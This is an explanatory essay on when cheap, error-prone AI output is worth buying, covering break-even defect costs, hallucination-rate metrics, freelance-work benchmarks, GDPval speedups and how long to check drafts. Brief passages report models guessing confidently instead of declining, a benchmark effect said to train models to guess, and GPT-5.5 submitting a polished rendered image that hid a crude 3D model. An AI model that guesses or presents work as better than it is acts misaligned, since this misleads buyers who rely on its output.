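# When low-quality AI output is worth paying for: errors, checking, debt and productivity

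## What low-quality AI output is and who pays for it

Generative AI systems write text and code, draw pictures and analyse data on request. Their output costs far less than human work of the same length, but its quality varies. Some is excellent, much is bland, and some contains plain mistakes. People and companies buy it, often knowing this. They accept lower quality for a lower price, as buyers of cheap tools do, but they often cannot tell by looking which parts of the output are faulty.

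Suppose an online shop has 2,000 products without descriptions. The owner gives an AI model each product's specification sheet and asks for a short text. Model makers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models. If each description takes 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs 0.7 cents, and the whole catalogue costs $14. A copywriter who charges $30 an hour and needs fifteen minutes per product would cost $15,000.

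Suppose the owner reads a sample and finds that 3 drafts in 100 state something false, such as "wool" for a jumper that is acrylic. Each of those drafts has a defect, a fault that would make the person who ordered the work send it back. The error rate is the share of drafts that have a defect before anyone checks them. Here it is 3%, or about 60 descriptions. Checking is the effort of finding out whether an output is right, and it can be done by a person, an automatic test or another AI system. An escaped defect is one that is still there when the text goes live. Rework is the time someone later spends repairing or redoing text that the shop had taken as finished.

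The $14 price of the text should have little bearing on whether the owner goes ahead. Reading all 2,000 drafts at a minute each takes 33 hours and costs $1,000 at the copywriter's rate, about seventy times the price of the text. Skipping the reading saves that money but leaves sixty false descriptions on the site. The owner then needs to know what a false description costs in refunds and lost business, and how much of that the shop bears. The decision also depends on what the shop would have done without AI. For a product that sells twice a year, it would probably have published no description.

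### What people mean by slop

Careless AI output is usually called slop. The programmer Simon Willison took up the word from a social media post by the user deepfates. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) writes that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional email is spam. He calls it slop when someone generates it mindlessly and pushes it on a person who never asked for it. *40 posts tagged “slop”*, a collection on his blog, reduces the test to two conditions, "unrequested and unreviewed".

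Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines slop differently, as "digital content of low quality" that is usually made in quantity with AI. This definition depends on the product, while Willison's depends on the conduct of whoever sent it. A flawless report that nobody read before forwarding it to people who hadn't asked for it is slop only by Willison's definition. A bad poem that somebody requested and read is slop only by the dictionary's, if it was mass-produced along with other bad poems.

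Willison uses "slop" more loosely than the two conditions suggest. In the collection, he calls a newspaper's summer reading list "classic slop" even though the newspaper had paid for it, so "unrequested" has to mean unrequested by the reader. He gives the same label to AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers posted in a Reddit debating forum, while noting that humans had reviewed the comments first.

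*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists three typical features of slop rather than defining it strictly. Slop looks more competent than its substance justifies, takes far less effort to make than it would have without AI, and suits mass production. The shop's catalogue clearly has the last two features, and sixty of its descriptions also have the first, because they name the wrong material in a fluent sentence.

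Ordinary users mean more by "slop" than any of these tests cover. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) sorted 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025, into themes that could overlap. Defects in the content came up in 305, complaints about platforms that keep pushing it in 110, and resistance or blame in 103. Entertainment came up in 80, mostly from people who enjoyed the content; one praised a video as "high-quality AI Slop". Some posters rejected anything AI had made, however good. Some creators objected that calling their partly AI-made work slop disregarded the hours they had put into it.

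The study's most telling result for a business buyer is that only 39 items concerned factual distortion, compared with 108 about visual faults such as fused limbs and 92 about cruelty and other moral offences in what the videos depicted. The sample explains much of this, since Li and Banks chose forums about video and images, and people who post about slop there are unlikely to be typical even of viewers. Still, a buyer who hears colleagues dismiss a tool's output as slop doesn't yet know whether the tool gets facts wrong. For commercial use, we can draw on each source to define slop as AI-generated material made in quantity with little care or review. Calling something slop is a judgment of that particular output and how somebody made it, and plenty of AI output doesn't deserve the label.

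Cheap, low-grade content for sale is much older than AI. Willison's collection records that librarians were calling it "vendor slurry" before language models wrote any of it. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, the formulaic commercial culture of his day, in terms that Kommers and colleagues think describe AI slop rather well. They add that two of his targets, Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures, have since become respectable. AI has made such content cheaper to produce. Kommers and colleagues argue that people want far more specialised content than humans can profitably supply, because the audience for most of it is too small to pay a writer, and that AI fills the gap. The slow-selling products in the shop's catalogue fit that argument. But Kommers and colleagues give no measurements to support it, and their own examples include employees producing deliverables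 they don't believe in and dictators producing propaganda, so demand from the people who order content doesn't show that it benefits the people who receive it.

### Cheap, mediocre, wrong, unreviewed

Complaints about AI output tend to run four properties together. Any one of them can occur without the other three.

An accountant asks a model for a spreadsheet formula, tests it against last year's totals and uses it. The formula is cheap but has nothing else wrong with it. A consultancy charges $20,000 for a market brief that two partners have read closely. Every figure in the brief is right, and its only fault is mediocrity, because it tells the client nothing new.

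Expensive AI work can have either of the other two faults on its own. In the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, which made it the most expensive of 73 models. A company that uses it for 200 such tasks in a pricing study spends over $5,000. If the study is otherwise excellent but the two analysts who read it miss an exchange rate applied upside down, its only fault is that it is wrong. If it contains no errors but the company publishes it before anyone opens the file, its only fault is that it is unreviewed, and the company was lucky because it had no grounds for knowing the study was correct.

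Mediocrity and falsehood need different remedies. A buyer can see mediocrity on reading the work and decide whether the price makes up for it. Falsehood is often harder to see, because a model writes "wool" as fluently as "acrylic", whichever is true. An Artificial Analysis benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), even if the document meets every grading criterion. Most clients would accept that rule for a contract, but few would want it applied to a birthday poem.

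Cheap text does tend to go unreviewed, for a reason the shop's cost figures don't show. A copywriter reads each description while writing it, so the $15,000 includes a first check that the $14 does not.

### Who pays, and who sees the defect first

Viewers rarely pay for AI-generated videos directly. Advertisers buy their attention, and the platform passes some of the revenue to the maker. According to Li and Banks, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality and requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. One AI melodrama about a poor ginger cat, which features a luxury car and an unexplained third leg, had 186.5 million views. Advertisers may never see such defects. Li and Banks add that platforms can also profit from scorn, since angry comments and mocking reposts count as engagement, so a defect need not reduce the maker's revenue.

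US public libraries that use the ebook service Hoopla pay a licence fee for whatever a member borrows from its catalogue. Willison reported in February 2025 that the catalogue was filling up with AI-written books, such as a fatty-liver cookbook promising 2,000 days of recipes. The library has already paid by the time the borrower discovers how bad the recipes are.

A client can inspect a supplier's work on delivery and refuse it if it is defective. The *Chicago Sun-Times* did not do this in May 2025, when it printed a summer reading list that attributed invented books to real authors. The list was in a section that the newspaper had paid to license from King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst. Victor Lim, a vice president of the newspaper's owner, told the news site 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section. Because it came from a newspaper publisher, they had assumed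 that an editor had already reviewed it.

An employer pays for staff time and perhaps a software subscription, but whoever receives an employee's document usually finds its faults first. In August 2025 Willison quoted a high-school science teacher whose colleague had brought AI-generated slides for the team's first lesson. After a quick scan, almost everyone agreed to use them, though they lacked material that the pupils' tests would cover. The teacher who read them properly noticed the gap, which the pupils would otherwise have discovered in the exam. Merriam-Webster counted such "workslop", work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair or redo it, among the nuisances of 2025. The employer pays for this rework through the wages of whoever does it, but never sees a separate bill.

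A firm may also buy software for its own use, and it may now get a small internal app from an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. If the app tracks returned goods, staff will notice within a day if it crashes, but they may not notice for months if it counts some refunds twice. A confusing structure or a security hole can go unnoticed until a programmer has to change the code or an attacker finds the hole. The firm has good reason to care about quality because it is the buyer and also bears most of the harm from defects, but it may have to wait a long time for evidence of them.

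The further the payer is from the person who first sees a defect, the less the payer learns from it. The shop hears about the acrylic jumper when a customer sends it back. If the customer doesn't complain and buys elsewhere next time, the shop doesn't learn of the error and leaves the description up.

### Why strong models still get things wrong

The leading models now do expert work but still make mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional output that matches industry standards. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra, the stronger of the two models, second to Claude Fable 5.2 in its overall index and first in a test of scientific research tasks. But in the same article, Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol, both at maximum effort.

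People easily misread those figures. The test, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* documents, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Among the rest it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

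hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

So the rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. The difference is large. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of 5.2, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. Dividing that 22% by the 32% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

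Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which means it answered roughly 59% of questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. On this evidence, a buyer who minds false answers more than missing ones would prefer the Google models, though Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

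These percentages don't predict how many of the shop's descriptions will be wrong. The questions are deliberately hard. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the set in October, it removed the "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to show differences between models. The questions also test recall, whereas the shop's model works from a specification sheet.

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never will. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is therefore training it to guess. Other failures have nothing to do with missing facts. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but a description of the wrong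 product is defective even if it is well written.

A newer version doesn't always make fewer mistakes, either. Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software because it left out key facts more often. An owner who measured a 3% error rate would have to measure again after switching models.

For the shop, a model's tendency to guess matters most when a specification sheet is missing information. Suppose two hundred sheets give no washing temperature. A model that guesses will write "wash at 40 degrees" for some of them, and those lines will look exactly like the correct ones. If the model instead leaves those lines empty, the owner can find them all with a single search.

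## When an imperfect output is worth its price

An output is good enough when using it, at its price and with its faults, leaves the buyer better off than the best alternative. The alternative may be a person's work, another tool or nothing. Whether an output is good enough therefore depends on its use and price as well as on the output itself.

In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) gave eight short word problems to a ChatGPT add-in that ran on GPT-4o, by now an old model. Seven of the spreadsheets met their standard. The eighth was supposed to add up a month of apple purchases. The add-in invented plausible prices and quantities and calculated each day's cost correctly, but it entered the costs as fixed numbers instead of formulas. Apart from a stray column of nonsense, the sheet would do as an illustration on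 a slide, but the daily costs wouldn't change if someone typed in their own prices.

Price matters too. A market trader might happily take a clumsy logo for $5 and refuse the same logo at $500.

### Pricing a defect in minutes

The efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth once tried shaving with two razors. He saved 44 seconds, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, tells this story in *Counting the Bandages* because studies of AI and productivity often leave out the time spent repairing mistakes. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask a model for a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but leaves two wrong figures in the brief that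 someone still has to deal with.

His remedy is to compare two complete workflows, A with the AI tool and B without it, on the same kind of task. T is the worker's time from receiving the task to handing over the result, including any checking and repair. After the handover, an auditor who doesn't know which workflow produced the result looks for defects. D equals 1 if the auditor would find one and 0 if not. With E for an average and Pr for a probability, the two quantities to measure are:

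time saved: τ = 1 − E[T_A] ÷ E[T_B]

excess escaped defects: δ = Pr(D_A = 1) − Pr(D_B = 1)

If the tool saves time and adds no defects, the buyer needs no further arithmetic. In one experiment on writing tasks that Lijo cites, people with AI took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. A tool that is slower and lets through more defects is just as easy to judge. Only a mixed result forces the buyer to weigh minutes against defects. Lijo declines to set a standard price for a defect, since a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide don't cost the same. He calculates the price at which the decision flips, the break-even defect cost:

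λ* = τ × E[T_B] ÷ δ

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes before any fixes, so it saves time overall as long as each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix downstream. If c is the number of minutes needed to fix one defect, the net saving per task is 18 − 0.03c minutes. The firm gains 12 minutes per task if c is 200 and loses 12 if c is 1,000.

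Health economists have long used the same ratio to compare a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit, and Lijo claims only to have applied it to AI. The ratio also applies to tools that slow work down but improve it. In one trial, physicians who had GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher on reasoning. A slower tool that prevents defects is worth using only when a defect costs more than the break-even amount.

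Suppose the copywriter would get 1 in 100 of the online shop's 2,000 product descriptions wrong. Unread AI text, with its 3% error rate, then adds 2 false descriptions per 100 and saves fifteen minutes per product. The shop breaks even if each extra false description costs it $375, which is 750 minutes at the copywriter's rate. A false description of a jumper that sells three times a year won't cost that much, but one on a bestseller might, after a few dozen returns. The owner could pay the copywriter for the bestsellers and use the model for the rest. If a product would otherwise have no description, the model saves no copywriting time and the formula doesn't apply, so the owner has to weigh extra sales against the cost of errors.

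The break-even estimate is only as precise as the defect count behind it. If an auditor finds 3 defects in 100 AI drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if unaided work never had a defect, an 18-minute saving would then give a break-even anywhere from about 3.5 to 48 hours. Auditors also miss defects. Lijo points out that missing the same share in both workflows makes δ look smaller than it is, so the break-even looks too high. If the auditor misses half of all defects, a true break-even of 300 minutes appears as 600.

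### The consultants who were faster and wrong

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for an experiment they called *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier separates tasks that AI does well from tasks that it does badly, and it is jagged because tasks on either side can look equally hard. On work that suited the model, consultants who used it were 25% faster and their quality scores were at least 30% higher. The researchers also chose, in advance, one task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the model handled badly. Lijo worked out the break-even costs from their results on that task:

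| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

In the bottom row, the consultants saved 11.5 minutes each and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so they saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer (11.5 ÷ 0.245). Having a colleague redo the analysis without AI would take 38 of those minutes. That leaves nine minutes to notice that the answer is wrong, and nothing to offset any harm to a client who has already acted on it. It is hard to see why any client would agree to those terms, and Lijo doubts that many would.

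The overview of prompting seems to have reduced accuracy further. Compared with consultants who had GPT-4 alone, those who also got the overview saved another 4.7 minutes but gave 10.6 more wrong answers per 100.

These figures don't estimate AI's effect on consulting in general, because the researchers chose the task so that the model would fail at it. The participants may also have lost little by answering wrongly, in which case it was reasonable of them not to check much. And GPT-4 is long out of date. Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, and writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations.

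The experiment remains useful because it measured both time and errors. Lijo restates nine published results on AI at work, and he could calculate a break-even only for this one. The others mostly report quality as a grade or score, so a buyer can't work out from them how many pieces of work somebody would have to send back.

### How the use changes the answer

Suppose a machine translation system saves 30 minutes per page compared with a human translator, but leaves a wrong phrase on 5 more pages in every 100. It breaks even if each additional faulty page loses 10 hours, whatever the page is for. On a listing for a second-hand lamp, the photograph makes up for much of what the words get wrong. A disappointed buyer can return the lamp, and the seller then loses an hour and the postage. The seller would probably never have hired a translator anyway, so the alternative is a listing that foreign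 buyers can't read.

Suppose the same system translates a drug label into Spanish and leaves the English word "once" untranslated in the instruction to take a tablet once a day. In Spanish, *once* means eleven. This translation may be no worse than the lamp's, but it isn't good enough for a drug label, because the patient has no photograph to check it against and the harm from an overdose far outweighs ten hours of a translator's time.

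Brainstorming tolerates a very high error rate, because people throw away the bad ideas. If a model suggests 20 names for a café and each has an independent 10% chance of being usable, the owner has an 88% chance of getting at least one. Reading the list takes two minutes, and the eighteen or so bad names need no further work. If all 20 are variations on one pun, the chance is much closer to 10%. The owner also has to be able to recognise a bad name on sight, which won't work for a name that seems good but is another café's registered trademark.

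A prototype's use can change after the buyer has accepted it. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon building an app to track returned goods, for a demonstration with invented data. The app counts some refunds twice, which doesn't matter in a demonstration. The demonstration goes well, and the next week the warehouse starts entering real returns, though nobody has judged the app good enough for the accounts. The same defect can now cost the firm money if it acts on the wrong totals.

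An average can also combine uses that a buyer should judge separately. Suppose a model reads 1,000 suppliers' invoices, saves three minutes on each and gets 999 right. At $30 an hour, that saves $1,500. On the remaining invoice it misplaces the decimal point, and the firm pays $480,000 instead of $4,800. An accuracy of 99.9% is excellent for small invoices, but a sensible firm would have a person approve any payment above, say, $10,000. That keeps most of the saving and lets someone catch the error that could ruin the firm.

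### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects, with human judges deciding whether a client would accept the result. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought examples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

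An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so it succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. Across all the agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, the video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

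Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) lists the next-highest scores in Anthropic's comparison as 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

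Better models account for only part of the rise. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

A buyer could use these scores to decide whether to try an agent before hiring a freelancer. If the agent fails, the buyer has paid for the attempt and still needs the freelancer. So the attempt is worth making when its total cost, including inspection time, is less than the freelancer's price multiplied by the chance of success. If success is equally likely at every price, a 15.8% chance justifies spending up to $100 on the average project, which cost $633. Fable 5 could have cost more than $100, since its limit was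 $150. A 41.3% chance justifies up to $261. On the median project, which cost $200, these amounts fall to $32 and $83, and a few hours of inspection could use up either.

The automation rate counts an agent's work only if it meets the standard of work that cost hundreds of dollars. A client who pays $20 might accept less, or might pay an animator to finish a half-good video, but the benchmark counts neither case as a success. In this respect it understates how often cheap work is worth buying.

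It may also overstate it, because evaluators took only 11 minutes on average and some faults show up much later. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the model would notice that it was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people had passed 6.3%. A buyer who relied on such a judge would accept a lot of work that a careful client would send back.

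The projects are also tidier than much paid work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they note that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

### "It's cheap and mostly right, so it's profitable"

People usually give this argument in two steps, but it needs four premises:

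1. The AI output costs much less than human work.
2. Most of the output is right.
3. The average defect costs less than the break-even amount.
4. The buyer bears the cost of the defects.

The low cost is real, but it has to include people's time as well as the tokens.

"Mostly right" can mean that most outputs have no defects, or that each output gets most things right. Only the first belongs in the break-even formula. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch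 sets for its employees. Work that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be a useful draft, but the 65% score can't be used in the formula as the share of outputs that are acceptable.

Suppose 97% of outputs really are free of defects, and unaided work has none. Then a defect can cost up to 33 times what the tool saves on one task before the tool is no longer worth buying. At 99% the limit is 100 times, and at 99.9% it is 1,000 times. Higher accuracy raises the limit, but whether a defect's cost stays below it depends on how people use the output.

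Often nobody knows what a defect costs, and Lijo doesn't try to measure it. A rough range is sometimes enough. If a false product description costs the shop between $5 and $100, the owner can go ahead, because even $100 is below the $375 break-even. If a wrong clause in a contract could cost anything from $100 to $1 million, the break-even probably falls within that range, and knowing that 97% of clauses are correct won't settle whether the tool is worth paying for. The buyer has to find out more about the cost or use the tool where mistakes do less damage.

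Experience can mislead a buyer when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Take the tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds 3 defects per 100 tasks. Suppose that 99 defects in 100 lose the firm ten minutes each, and the other one loses it 200,000 minutes, or $100,000 at $30 an hour. The average loss per defect is then about 2,010 minutes, far above the break-even of 600, and the firm loses 42 minutes per task in the long run. But after 1,000 tasks it will have had only about 30 defects, and there is a 74% chance that all of them were small. Its records would then show a saving of nearly 18 minutes per task. It would need about 10,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a large loss. A small firm might not survive that loss, even if the tool saved time on average.

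The calculation changes again when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose each defect wastes 2,000 minutes, 200 of the firm's time and 1,800 of its clients'. The firm buys the tool because its own loss of 200 minutes per defect is below its break-even point of 600. On average, it gains 12 minutes per task, while its clients lose 54.

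## What it costs to check AI output

The firm could catch many of these defects before its clients do by having someone check each output. But checking uses up some of the time the tool saves, and on long tasks it can use up most of it.

### How checking differs from making

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort that people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and suitable. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished from The Conversation, Feigh notes that someone writing a market brief usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking one has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like.

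People bear the burden of checking AI output because they remain responsible for work they didn't do themselves. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a practitioner who goes through AI results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it", and who feels that the job has become harder with AI.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Feigh compares checkers to airport security staff, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones. In the online shop's catalogue, where 3 descriptions in 100 are false, a reader reads about 32 correct descriptions for every false one. When the reader finds an error, somebody has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified if the fix needed more work.

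Feigh writes that checking is no simpler than creating, but some of the evidence is indirect, such as an analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they have produced far better than what they have only read. Remembering a text isn't the same as finding errors in it. Some checks are also quicker than the work itself. It takes seconds to compare "wool" with the fibre listed on a specification sheet. Checking takes more effort when there is nothing to compare the output with. If a market brief leaves out the client's main competitor, only someone who knows the market will notice.

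### A ceiling on the time saved

Let H be the minutes that a task takes without AI. With AI, the worker spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking. Repairs come on top of that, so the task takes at least P + L + V minutes. Lijo derives a ceiling from this:

speedup ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)

A report might take an hour to write by hand. With an AI tool, it might take 3 minutes to specify, 2 to generate and 15 to check, which makes the work at most three times faster. If the model answered instantly, the limit would rise only to 3.3. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that a faster machine doesn't speed up limits the speedup of the whole job. A worker who does something else while the model runs can leave generation time out of the sum, but specifying and checking still need the worker's attention.

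### GDPval and the hundredfold claim

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that leading models could do expert office work roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than the experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the claim but noted that the figures count only the model's running time and the price of using it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from professionals' actual work in 44 occupations. Experts compared models' work with a professional's on 220 tasks, without labels showing which was which. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5, making it 90 times faster. The experts preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. But reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes.

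The paper also estimates the speedup for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the model's version isn't better than their own. With M for the model's time, R for review time and w for the share of comparisons that the model wins, the formula is:

speedup = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w) × H) = 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

The professional could also keep asking for new versions until one is good enough. The results for four models are:

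| Model | Comparisons won | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Counting review time reverses the order. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but a professional who used it this way would have finished later than one who worked without it. At GPT-5's speed, one attempt takes 113.5 minutes including review and saves 404 minutes if it succeeds, so more than 28% of attempts must succeed for them to save time on average.

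The formula's harshest assumption is that every losing draft needs a full redo. Lijo replaces it with a range. If repairs took no time, GPT-5's speedup would be 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56, so the true figure for this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the losing GPT-5 drafts, which allows a rough estimate within that range. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". A firm that redid only the unusable drafts would redo about 18% of all drafts (29% of 61%) and work about 2.2 times faster, but it would accept some work worse than its own staff's.

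Models have improved a lot since then, and in later GDPval results the best one won or tied about 74% of comparisons. If a tie is good enough, and if generation and review take as long as they did for GPT-5, the speedup with one try is 404 ÷ (113.5 + 0.26 × 404), or 1.85. Repeated tries raise it to 2.6. Part of the improvement over GPT-5 comes from counting ties, which the 39% left out. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article on its test scores (2026). Even a model that always succeeded couldn't exceed a speedup of 3.56 unless review got faster.

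The 109 minutes may be too high for ordinary office use, since the graders were ranking two or more versions and writing detailed reasons. But other parts of the calculation make the speedups look too good. The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. The formula also assumes that the reviewer finds every fault. Patwardhan and colleagues add that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which experts saw in about 3% of the losing drafts.

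### How much checking is worth doing

The ceiling takes checking time as given. Lijo also works out how long a sensible worker would check, using search theory, which Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. The model has four quantities:

- q is the error rate of the drafts.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- R is now the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect that the checker finds.
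- c is the number of minutes that an escaped defect costs later on.

A person who searches steadily, with no idea where the defect is, finds it within V minutes with probability

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each extra minute finds fewer defects than the one before.

A defect costs R minutes if the checker finds it and c minutes if it escapes. The total expected cost of checking for V minutes is therefore

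V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term. It finds a defect with a probability of about (q/κ) × exp(−V/κ), and every find saves c − R minutes. The worker should go on until the gain from another minute has fallen to exactly one minute:

(q/κ) × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

Before any checking, V is 0 and the left side is q(c − R)/κ. If that is below 1, even the first minute isn't worth spending. Checking therefore pays only when the error rate is above a threshold:

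q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, solving the same equation for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%.

The formula's results vary widely across the shop's products. Suppose it takes a minute on average to find a false statement and another minute to correct it. On a slow seller, where a missed error costs $5, or ten minutes at the copywriter's rate, the threshold is 11%, so the owner shouldn't check descriptions with a 3% error rate. On a bestseller, where a missed error costs $375, the threshold is 0.13%, and the best checking time at the same error rate is about three minutes.

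### Why a better model may not mean fewer defects

A worker who follows this rule lets through a share of defective drafts equal to q × exp(−V*/κ). Putting in the formula for V* gives q†, whatever the error rate was to begin with. In Lijo's example, the results are:

| Error rate of the drafts | Minutes of checking | Share that go out with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
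| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

The worker stops checking when the remaining chance of a hidden defect is too small to justify another minute. With a better model, the worker reaches that threshold sooner, so the work goes faster but clients receive just as many defects. Clients receive fewer defects only when the model's error rate is already below the threshold and the worker no longer checks at all.

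Making defects easier to find, by contrast, can reduce both checking time and the share of defective briefs that go out. If each figure in a brief came with a link to its source, κ might fall from 5 minutes to 2.5. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time would then fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of defective briefs that go out would halve to 0.42%. A buyer might therefore do better with a tool whose output is easier to check than with one that is slightly more accurate.

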